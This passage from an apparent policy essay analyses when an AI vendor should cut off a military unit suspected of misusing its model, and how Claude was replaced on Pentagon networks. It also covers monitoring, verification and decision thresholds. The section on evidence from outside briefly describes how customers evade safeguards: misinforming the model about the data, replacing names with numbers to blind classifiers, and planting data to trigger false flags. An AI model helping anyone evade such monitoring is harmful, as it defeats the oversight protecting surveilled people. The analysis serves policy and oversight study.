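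But the mistakes won't be independent. If the classifier flags a harmless request because it lists names and phone numbers, it will probably flag the next request from the same project for the same reason. If the chance of this is 50%, a second flag multiplies the odds of misuse by only 1.9 (95% divided by 50%), and the probability of misuse rises from 0.9% to 1.8%.

Counting flags over a month has the same problem. A typical unit that sends 10,000 requests will get about 10 flags if all of them are harmless and about 105 if 1% are misuse, which is a clear difference. But a unit that lawfully hunts militants might get 100 false flags, because 1% of its requests are wrongly flagged. The vendor could hardly tell this unit from one with 1% misuse by their totals. It could compare the unit with others that do similar work, if it knew what work they did.

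To fix this, the vendor needs evidence that could contradict the classifier, rather than more flags of the same kind. Such evidence could be the name of the database the unit is using, or an account from someone who has watched the unit work.

### Evidence from outside

The prime contractor is the quickest source of such evidence. Palantir runs the platform, so it may know which databases a unit has connected and could tell Anthropic within days, but it would be informing on its own customer. Even asking is risky for the vendor, because the Pentagon complained in its official justification for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk that the company's leadership had questioned a use of Claude, apparently in the Venezuela operation.

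Amodei also distrusted the monitoring that Palantir offered. According to The Decoder, his leaked memo described a Palantir classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir saw Anthropic's problem as unhappy employees, whom it could placate by making what was happening "invisible to them". This is only Amodei's view of Palantir, but a vendor that lets the prime contractor run the classifier depends on the contractor to report what the classifier finds.

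The other channels are much slower. In October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) began intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, with help from telephone companies. This table shows when the public learned about it from each source.

| Source | When | Time since the programme began |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, which had held the story for about a year at the government's request | December 2005 | 4 years |
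| Mark Klein, a retired technician at the telephone company AT&T | Spring 2006 | 4½ years |
| A federal district court, which ruled the programme unlawful | August 2006 | Nearly 5 years |
| Inspectors general of five agencies, in an unclassified report | July 2009 | Nearly 8 years |

An AI vendor that had to wait four years would have replaced its model several times by then. Press reports can come sooner. Microsoft acted on them in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military unit, but a vendor can't rely on journalists to find the right unit.

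Klein was in roughly the position of a vendor's engineer. He had seen the equipment that copied internet traffic into a locked room in San Francisco, but he couldn't see what the NSA did with the traffic. His documents supported a lawsuit against AT&T, until Congress gave the telephone companies immunity in 2008.

Secrecy makes the courts a particularly unreliable source of information. An appeals court threw out the 2006 ruling a year later because the people suing couldn't show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. A vendor's claim for breach of contract could fail in a similar way. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to resolve part of a long dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft because doing so would have exposed military secrets. It left the Navy and the manufacturers where they had stood when the suit began.

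If a contractor, a whistleblower and a journalist each have a 10% chance of exposing the unit within a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 27%. That is below the roughly 41% that a vendor needed in the earlier example once the customer had a second supplier.

A customer that knows the vendor is watching can also mislead it. Amodei claimed in his memo that getting around a model's safeguards is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". The unit can describe its list of protesters as foreign militants or as fictional people in a training exercise. It can replace names with numbers before using the model and match them up afterwards, so the classifier has almost nothing to detect. It can also send the suspicious part of the job to another vendor's model.

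Outsiders also have reasons to deceive the vendor. A hostile state would benefit if the vendor cut off an army during a war, so it might forge a document about surveillance and pass it to a newspaper. If it knew how the vendor's classifiers worked, it could plant American phone numbers in files it expected the army to capture, so that the army's legitimate requests would trigger them. A vendor that can't see the requests can't check any of this itself and has to ask the customer, who will deny the misuse whether or not it happened.

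### Ways to verify use without exposing secrets

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem in confirming that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, because the measurements they need could reveal the warhead's design. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that hide the measurements and show the inspector only whether the object passed. The equivalent for AI is software on the classified network that screens every request and releases only a result that the vendor and the military have agreed to share.

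The simplest version is a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. For each request, software computes a hash from the new record and the previous record's hash. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data used to compute it. The customer regularly sends the vendor only the latest hash. If a dispute arises later, an investigator can check the full log against the vendor's hashes and detect any alteration. Web browsers already rely on logs of this type to catch fraudulent security certificates. However, the log won't include requests that bypass it, and someone with clearance still has to read it.

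A more ambitious version uses processors that run a program in protected memory and sign a statement identifying exactly which program ran. The vendor could receive a signed daily count of flagged requests without seeing the requests. Cloud companies already sell this kind of computing, but it is weakest against whoever has the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which the customer or its cloud provider has on a classified network.

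Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. They prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data that went into it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generated a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, which is much too slow for a busy service with a larger model. Proving only the output of a small classifier would take less computation.

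These methods can show that the agreed software screened the requests, or that nobody changed the records, but none can show whether the people in the spreadsheet are militants or protesters, or whether a court approved the search.

An inspector with clearance could read a random sample of a unit's requests, ask for the legal authority behind the doubtful ones, and tell the vendor only whether the unit had broken the policy. If 1% of the unit's requests are misuse, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Across the whole department, where misuse is 1 request in 100,000, inspectors would have to sample about 300,000 requests for the same chance. They should therefore sample unit by unit, perhaps starting with the units that have the most flags.

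Review by an inspector is the most mature of the proposals because it needs no new technology. Justice Department lawyers already review the NSA's choices of foreign targets under one part of FISA. The Pentagon would have to agree to a similar review of compliance with a private company's rules, and it has shown no sign of wanting one. But an inspector would not give the vendor the power to disable anything, and that power is what President Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent. Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military, not a private company. The arrangement would also fit that view, because Anthropic would learn only whether the unit had kept its promise.

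## How sure a vendor should be before it cuts off access

A classifier's flag, a contractor's tip or even an inspector's report will usually leave the vendor with some doubt about whether the unit broke the rules. If the vendor waits for certainty, it will almost never act on a classified network, but if it acts on every suspicion, most of the units it cuts off will have done nothing wrong. How much doubt it should accept depends on how bad it would be to cut off a unit that followed the rules, compared with leaving access in place for one that broke them.

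### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the unit is misusing the model, given everything the vendor knows. Let C be the cost of cutting off a unit that did nothing wrong, and H the net harm avoided by cutting off one that did. A cutoff has an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It beats doing nothing when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

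p > C / (C + H)

The right-hand side is the cutoff threshold. If H is four times C, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A vendor that is 25% sure should cut off access, even though it will be wrong three times out of four, because the misuse is four times as bad as a mistaken cutoff.

If losing the model during an operation would harm an innocent unit five times as much, and H stays the same, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 4), or about 56%. A vendor that is 40% sure should then cut off the unit before or after the operation, but not during it.

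The vendor has to be sure what the contract prohibits as well as what the customer did, so ambiguous contract wording lowers p. In the earlier example, a single classifier flag meant a 0.9% chance of misuse, which is far below either threshold.

### What belongs in C and H

C includes any lives that depend on the service, the work of other people who use the same account, and the customer's trust in the vendor. C also depends on how soon the unit can find a substitute. In February 2026 an official told Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

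It is sometimes unclear whether cutting off access would cause harm or prevent it. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Removing the model during such a campaign might expose troops to a threat it would have found, or it might prevent a strike on the wrong building. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A vendor can't say much about the effect of removing its model if it can't tell whether the model helped choose a target.

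H is a net figure, so the vendor has to subtract harm that would happen even if it cut off access. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else. Suppose a rival's model would let the unit do three-quarters of the same damage. H then falls from four times C to C, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%.

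An innocent unit could also switch to the rival, which reduces C. If both fall by three-quarters, the threshold goes back to 20%. But they probably won't fall equally during an operation. A unit building files on citizens can wait a week for the new supplier, but a unit tracking incoming missiles can't.

The vendor should also subtract any good that the forbidden activity does. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, pointed out that AI analysis of public information might help intelligence agencies find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations. People who disagree about these benefits will calculate different thresholds from the same evidence.

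The vendor's own losses can distort the choice. Suppose that retaliation costs the vendor R whenever it cuts off a unit, whether or not the unit was guilty. If the vendor counts this cost in full, its threshold becomes:

p > (C + R) / (C + H)

With C = 10 and H = 40, an R of 20 raises the threshold from 20% to 60%. At an R of 40, even certainty isn't enough. The public has little reason to want the vendor to weigh its own revenue so heavily. In April 2026, the appeals court that refused to pause the Pentagon's designation described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic's directors would have to take that risk much more seriously than the court did.

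The distortion can also make a vendor too quick to cut off access, because soldiers, rather than the vendor, bear most of C. If staff threaten to resign over a news story, executives might count only a tenth of the harm to an innocent unit. Their threshold would then be 1/(1 + 40), or about 2%.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Besides the two options considered so far, the vendor can respond in milder ways, each with its own drawbacks. The next table gives illustrative values on the same scale, such as a C of 10 and an H of 40 for restricting one unit. Suspending every unit avoids more harm than restricting one because it also stops misuse that the vendor hasn't noticed.

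| Response | Cost if the unit is innocent | Harm avoided if it is guilty | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Better than the next milder response if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer about it | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Send a formal warning | 2 | 20 | 9% | 13% |
| Restrict one unit | 10 | 40 | 20% | 29% |
| Suspend every unit | 50 | 60 | 45% | 67% |
| End the contract at once | 150 | 65 | 70% | 95% |

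A vendor that is 50% sure would do better to suspend everyone than to do nothing, but restricting the one unit would be better still. Restricting the unit has an expected value of 15 (half of 40 minus half of 10), compared with 5 for suspending everyone. To justify a drastic response, the vendor has to show that it is better than a milder one. This is why ending the contract requires near certainty here, even though it beats doing nothing at 70% certainty.

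Withholding the next model version probably requires more certainty than restricting a unit and less than suspending everyone, since it affects every user but takes months to do much harm.

Asking a question has two drawbacks. It warns a guilty unit, which may start disguising its requests, so the harm avoided could be much less than 10, or even negative. It can also provoke the customer, as it apparently did after the Venezuela operation. If the vendor expects retaliation to harm it by just 2, its threshold for asking rises from 5% to 24%.

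A vendor's fear of asking what a unit was doing is also bad for the Pentagon. An explanation from the Pentagon would clear up many suspicions, but a vendor that is afraid to ask will keep them and may eventually act on them.

### Waiting for better evidence

Suppose the vendor is 30% sure and can either restrict the unit today or first spend a week on an inquiry that will settle the matter. Acting today is worth 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = 5. If the vendor waits, it will never restrict an innocent unit, but a guilty one will do further harm, d, during the week. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (40 − d), which is more than 5 unless d is above about 23, so the vendor should wait unless more than half of the avoidable harm would happen that week.

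If the vendor is already 80% sure, waiting makes sense only if d is below 2.5, because the vendor has little left to learn and the unit is probably guilty.

An inquiry into a classified programme may well settle nothing. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter within the week, and otherwise leaves the vendor as unsure as before. For the vendor that is 30% sure, the most harm worth tolerating during the week then falls from 23 to 2.3. An ongoing inquiry is a good reason to delay a cutoff only if it is likely to find something.

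The harm from delay differs between the two red lines. A unit that builds files on people adds names every day, and a later cutoff won't erase the names it already has. If the unit will finish in a fortnight, a month-long inquiry will end too late to protect anyone. A weapon that picks its own targets could do most of its harm in an hour, but soldiers it protects could also die in an hour without it. Both H and C are then very large and the vendor has no time to find out more, so it should settle its doubts about weapons before it supplies the model.

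A vendor should require less certainty before a response it can easily reverse, because a mistake does less harm. For example, it could restrict a unit's access for 72 hours and restore it automatically unless new evidence turned up. That would be reasonable for a moderate suspicion in an office that sorts documents, but it works badly in an operation, where the unit might need the model during those 72 hours. Some of the damage also lasts after access returns, because a commander who has lost the model once will want another supplier.

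### Borrowing a legal standard of proof

A vendor could set its threshold using one of the standards of proof that courts apply, which many people roughly understand, and is unlikely to tell a general that it requires a probability of 29%. Courts don't attach official percentages to most of these standards, so the figures in the table below for reasonable suspicion and for clear and convincing evidence are rough conventions. The last column shows what each standard implies about the costs.

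| Standard | Typical use in American law | Approximate probability | Suits a response where C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Police briefly stop and question someone | 30% | Less than half of H |
| Balance of probabilities | A civil claim for damages | Just over 50% | Equal to H |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A court commits someone to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | Three times H |

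On the earlier numbers, reasonable suspicion would be about the right standard for restricting one unit, while suspending everyone would need something close to clear and convincing evidence. Ending the contract at once would need more than any of the three standards, nearer to the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. If a transition period reduced the harm to an innocent customer from 150 to 60, the certainty needed to end the contract would fall from 95% to 67%.

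To have reasonable suspicion, police officers must be able to point to specific facts, and vendors should hold themselves to the same requirement. An example of such a fact is "The unit connected a database of American phone locations on 3 May." A high classifier score that nobody can explain would not count.

But legal standards of proof work partly because the accused can answer and a neutral person decides. Even if a vendor requires clear and convincing evidence, it may judge its own dispute less reliably than an outsider who uses the lower standard of the balance of probabilities.

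The customer also controls most of the evidence. When someone destroys or hides documents in a lawsuit, the court can sometimes tell the jury to assume that the documents were damaging. A contract could similarly let the vendor restrict a unit if the Pentagon refused to answer the vendor's questions within ten days. But the Pentagon would refuse to discuss many lawful programmes. If innocent units are as likely as guilty ones to stay silent, silence is not evidence of misuse, and the vendor would be penalising units for secrecy. It would be fairer to let the Pentagon give its answers to a third party with security clearance instead of the vendor.

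### What vendors have published

No AI vendor appears to have published a required level of confidence, or a procedure for deciding, that applies to government customers.

Under the general rule in its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects that they "may have violated" the policy. The same suspicion can therefore justify anything from a warning to termination. This test is weaker than reasonable suspicion because it doesn't require specific facts. The rule makes some sense for a company with a huge number of customers, where an innocent one can usually switch to a competitor the same afternoon, but it would be a very bad rule for a military customer.

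The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be of a violation before it enforces the restrictions it agrees with government customers. It is clearer about what counts as surveillance. For ordinary customers, the ban on tracking people without their consent expressly covers "analysis of previously collected data", so a single search through purchased phone records would probably break it. If a military contract used the same words, the vendor would be surer of what the rule prohibits but just as unsure of what the customer had done.

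OpenAI's announcement gives no standard or procedure either, though its contract's blacked-out section on system oversight may contain one. If it does, the Pentagon's lawyers know what would trigger a cutoff, but the analysts using the model may not.

### Strict or lenient

A vendor that demands strong evidence before it cuts off access protects innocent units but makes misuse less risky. Suppose 1,000 units use a model and 10 of them misuse it. Moderate evidence turns up against half of the guilty units and 5% of the innocent ones. Strong evidence turns up against 15% of the guilty units and 0.1% of the innocent ones. The last column applies the earlier deterrence formula, (ab − f) × L, to a customer with a second supplier, so L is 5. The threat deters a unit only if the result is more than 2, the gain from misuse.

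| Vendor acts on | Guilty units cut off | Innocent units cut off | Share of cutoffs that are right | (ab − f) × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate evidence | 5 | About 50 | 9% | 2.25 |
| Strong evidence | 1 or 2 | About 1 | 60% | 0.75 |

Only the lenient rule deters the units, but it cuts off about ten innocent units for every guilty one. These cutoffs are mistakes when judged individually, because each unit has about a 9% chance of being guilty, and even restricting a unit is better than doing nothing only if that chance is at least 20%. If the rule worked perfectly, the ten guilty units would stop their misuse and every remaining cutoff would hit an innocent unit.

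The lenient rule could still be worthwhile if each of the ten units it deterred would otherwise have done more than 50 of harm, since fifty wrongful restrictions at a loss of 10 each total 500. That is possible, because a cutoff saves 40 even after the misuse has begun, while deterrence prevents the misuse from the start. But fifty wrongful cutoffs would also lead commanders to look for other suppliers, and L would fall until the lenient rule didn't deter anyone either.

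A strict threshold therefore seems right for suspending a whole service or ending a contract. The vendor can recover some of the lost deterrence by asking questions and issuing warnings on weaker evidence. These do little harm to an innocent unit, and a guilty unit will at least learn that somebody has noticed.

### Whether to announce the threshold

If the customer knows the rule, an innocent unit has less reason to fear an arbitrary cutoff, and Schelling's unspoken assurance ("if you stop I won't") becomes explicit. The rule also restrains the vendor, because an executive has to explain how the evidence meets the published standard before cutting off a unit over an embarrassing headline, and also has to explain any decision to ignore strong evidence.

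The Pentagon's uncertainty about Claude has already hurt Anthropic. According to the appeals court's opinion (on file at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". A published promise to raise any objection with named officials first, and to give notice before stopping any service, would have eased some of that worry.

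Publishing the standard also has drawbacks. A unit that knows what the vendor treats as strong evidence can avoid producing it, for example by keeping each search just below the size that triggers a review. A precise number would add little, because no outsider could check whether the vendor was 75% sure. And if a vendor announces that it will suspend military units on reasonable suspicion, the Pentagon might exclude it before it has suspended anyone.

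The vendor can avoid most of these problems by publishing the procedure and keeping its detection methods secret, including the patterns its classifiers look for. The published procedure would cover whom the vendor will contact, how long the customer has to reply, which standard applies to each response by the vendor, and how the customer can appeal.

A promise never to cut off a unit in the middle of an operation would reassure commanders more than anything else the vendor could say, but it is harder to write. A unit that spends a year building files can call the whole year an operation. The promise would need a time limit, or an official outside the unit to confirm that lives depend on the model that week.

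### The case against a private veto

All of this assumes that the vendor should make the decision, which the Pentagon rejects. Emil Michael said that the rules of the US military can't be "in the hands of one private company" (quoted by Toh and Mullins). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argued that companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). AFPI's Thayer objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wanted the terms of war to be defined by the people most accountable to American voters, who can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

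Some critics of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that corporations were gaining power over wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations". She meant both the targeting recommendations their models produce and the guardrails that limit what a state can do.

Rozenshtein offered a useful test for anyone who trusts Anthropic more than the current administration. He imagined a future president whose AI supplier was xAI. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, he argued, the president should be free to drop the company. A rule that lets Anthropic suspend a military unit's access on its own judgement would let xAI do the same for its own reasons.

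AFPI's argument is convincing for lawful operations. It is weaker when legality is in doubt, because the Pentagon initially decides whether its own conduct is legal, often in secret, and voters can't punish officials for a programme they have never heard of. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), agreed with Amodei that surveillance law is inadequate in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They added that enforcement of existing protections is weak and open to abuse. On that view, the vendor's restrictions matter because few other safeguards work, but that is at least as much a reason to improve the law as to give vendors a veto.

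### The case for a right to refuse

Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* described the quarrel as a fairly ordinary procurement disagreement. The military decides what to buy, companies decide what to sell and on what conditions, and either can walk away. It cited the example of a group of companies that had pledged not to weaponise general-purpose robots.

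Rozenshtein agreed that companies may choose their customers and terms, but he wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then decide which missions the jet could fly. Under his solution, Anthropic may keep its red lines and the Pentagon may find another vendor. Thayer also accepted that a company may decline the government's business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed.

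So both sides largely accept that a vendor may refuse to supply the military in the first place, but they disagree about whether it may stop once the military depends on its model. A cutoff at that point would hurt people who had no part in the misuse. That is a good reason to require notice and a transition period, but not to make the vendor serve indefinitely, particularly if the customer broke the promise on which the vendor agreed to supply the model.

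Vendors also have some relevant expertise. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Anthropic probably does know better than a general whether Claude will confuse an ambulance with an army truck. It has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so it has a stronger claim to set limits on weapons than on surveillance.

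### Proposals for an outside judge

An outside judge could decide whether the unit broke the rules and leave the vendor to decide how to respond. The quickest option would be an auditor with a security clearance, like the inspector described earlier, whom the vendor and the Pentagon choose jointly before any dispute. A yes or no within days would raise the vendor's confidence more than any improvement in its classifiers. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again might avoid findings that annoy the Pentagon, since it is the larger party.

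The Pentagon's inspector general already has legal powers to examine the department's programmes and investigators with security clearances. But a use that breaks a vendor's policy without breaking the law may fall outside the office's remit, and inspectors general can only recommend changes, not order a unit to stop. They are also less independent than judges, because the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

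Many writers on the dispute would prefer Congress to set the rules. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) called the present system of regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Rozenshtein objected that the rules now depend on which chief executive and defence secretary are in office, and argued that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that military AI systems should have to meet standards for privacy, robustness and oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

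*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse, which might include domestic intelligence and criminal investigations, and ban AI in them by default. To use a model for one of these functions, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, who may use it and for what. Congress would then have to pass a law approving that deployment, possibly with an expiry date. A new congressional office with technical experts, some with security clearances, would examine the plans.

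This would make a vendor's decision much easier, because the vendor could check whether Congress had approved the deployment rather than judge whether a search of purchased records amounts to surveillance. O'Keefe would also impose civil and criminal penalties on vendors that wilfully help with an illegal deployment, which would give a vendor that fears retaliation for stopping a reason to stop anyway.

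O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and that giving it this job might leave the government unable to use AI where it should. Congress would also be far too slow to judge a particular suspicion. It could forbid the files in advance, but somebody would still have to discover that the unit was building them and decide within the week whether to stop it. A cleared auditor could do this if the law required the Pentagon to let one in. The vendor would then need the auditor's finding before it could restrict the unit, but it could still leave after a fixed notice period, even if the auditor disagreed.

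## How quickly a military can replace its AI supplier

A notice period protects a military customer only if it is long enough to install another model. The Pentagon spent more than six months replacing Claude on its classified networks, partly because the approvals, software and user habits that a model depends on there don't transfer easily to its successor.

### What has to change along with the model

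Before a model can run on a classified network, an official has to accept the security risks of the whole system around it, including the servers and the software that connects it to secret data. Replacing the model reopens that decision. In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Reuters, published in Air Force Times, 2026), one contractor said recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

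Palantir also had to rebuild parts of its Maven Smart System because people had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks) inside it. A prompt that works well with one model may fail with another, which might refuse a step or return its answer in a format the next program can't read. One IT contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

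Small failure rates compound in a long workflow. If a workflow sends ten prompts in a row and each still works 98% of the time after a change of supplier, the whole workflow succeeds only 82% of the time (0.98^10). Somebody then has to find the prompts that fail, rewrite them and test everything again.

A defence official quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) said that the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model, and that a command that had run its combat data through Claude would get worse results from a replacement. The official may have used "training" loosely, since Anthropic's officials said in sworn statements that a deployed Claude Gov model does not learn from use. The hours probably went into instructions, reference data and tests. A command could reuse much, but not all, of that work with another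 model.

Contractors also had to find where they were using Claude. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) pointed out that even producing an accurate inventory can be complicated.

Some staff didn't want to switch. The IT contractor said operators had only just become comfortable using AI, and a Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some people were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. A determined customer could therefore probably switch faster than the Pentagon's experience suggests.

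### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks when the dispute became public. "It will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle," a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved twice. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February allowed six months, until 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. According to CBS News, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and only Davies could grant exemptions. She issued a nearly identical order on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

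The order was slow to reach contractors. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. On 9 July, the Air Force's research laboratory wrote to its contractors, telling them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. A contractor that first heard of the deadline from this letter had already lost more than half of the 180 days.

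US forces were still using Claude in their operations against Iran after the formal designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

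The best evidence of how far the migration got is what Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September, 195 days after the break. He said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If "months ago" means at least two months, Palantir had replaced Claude in Maven by about mid-July, within five months of the break, which is much faster than Saunders's 12 to 18 months.

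Michael had an obvious interest in making the migration look easy, and he didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or requests. The remaining tenth might include the hardest cases. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. One official disagreed about the overall result, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, and complained, for example, of not being able to use it from an email inbox, which a better model wouldn't fix.

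The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it met the 29 September deadline. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cited of its struggle to remove Claude dated from March. By late October, an appeals court had upheld one of the designations and Anthropic was seeking a rehearing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so the Pentagon had little reason to reverse course. It had very probably removed Claude from Maven and most other classified systems by December. A few exempted systems may remain, and the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that the Pentagon could make exceptions when it wanted a particular model.

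### Who replaced it

The Pentagon made its first two replacement deals in the week of the break. xAI reached an agreement for classified systems by 23 February, after reportedly telling officials that it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. OpenAI signed on 27 February.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later. According to its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold secret and more sensitive information, and permit "lawful operational use".

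| Supplier | Date of agreement or announcement | What it mainly offers | Published or reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | By 23 February; announced again on 1 May | Grok models | All lawful use |
| OpenAI | 27 February, with wording added on 2 March; announced again on 1 May | GPT models | All lawful purposes, with exceptions |
| Google | Late April; announced on 1 May | Gemini models | Lawful use, with no veto for Google |
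| Nvidia | 1 May | Chips and open-weight models | Lawful operational use |
| Reflection | 1 May | Open-weight models, still in development | Lawful operational use |
| Microsoft and Amazon Web Services | 1 May | Cloud computing | Lawful operational use |
| Oracle | 1 May | Cloud computing | Lawful operational use |

The Pentagon had less choice than a list of eight suppliers suggests. Three of them chiefly provide the computers that models run on. Another, the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection, had not publicly released a model when Senator Warren, a Democrat, questioned Hegseth about the agreements in July (Warren 2026). For the most demanding work, the Pentagon could replace Claude with models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

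A military may still have to wait to use a model after reaching an agreement with its supplier. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the eight companies were still finalising details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DefenseScoop couldn't establish which ones had full authorisation (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, Grok and ChatGPT didn't join Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

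The full terms are mostly secret. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had signed the same language, and whether any had got terms that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. The answer would show how much a vendor could still get by bargaining.

The Pentagon had good reasons to want several suppliers even without the dispute. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake because its developer might have fallen behind. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop the change was "long overdue". She argued that staff who can compare several models learn faster where each one fails.

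But adding models doesn't make the Pentagon less dependent on the companies that connect them to its data. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and can now choose among several models to put in it, while the Pentagon has no comparable range of alternatives to Maven. Losing Palantir should therefore worry a commander more than losing any single model developer.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

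The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Pentagon can copy them onto a classified server and run the model for as long as the hardware works. The developer could publish later versions under a stricter licence, but the Pentagon's existing copy would still run.

The developer of an open-weight model also couldn't easily get a court to stop the military from using it. Many open licences can't be revoked as long as the user follows their terms. Even if the government used the weights without permission, federal law generally limits a copyright or patent owner to suing for money, so a judge would not order the Pentagon to stop using the model.

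Michael described open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department. Nvidia publishes a series of open-source language models, but it's unclear whether its agreement covers them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Pentagon doesn't need an agreement to run a public model, although it may want engineers who can adapt and fix it. OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and can't take them back whatever happens to its classified contract.

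An open-weight model limits how much a military can lose in a cutoff. If it does a job 70% as well as the best closed model, a unit that has it installed loses at most 30% of the value of that job once it has switched. The limit varies a lot with the job. An open-weight model may be a poor substitute when the job is finding obscure flaws in an enemy's software, but it would probably be good enough for building files on citizens, as would an outdated version of Claude.

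The Pentagon has to pay to prepare a backup model in advance. It needs servers, security approval and staff who have tested the model on real tasks. A backup that nobody has installed is not much use to a unit whose main model stops working during an operation.

### How long a sudden cutoff would hurt

A cutoff can leave a unit with no working model for a time, and then with a replacement that does the work less well for a longer period.

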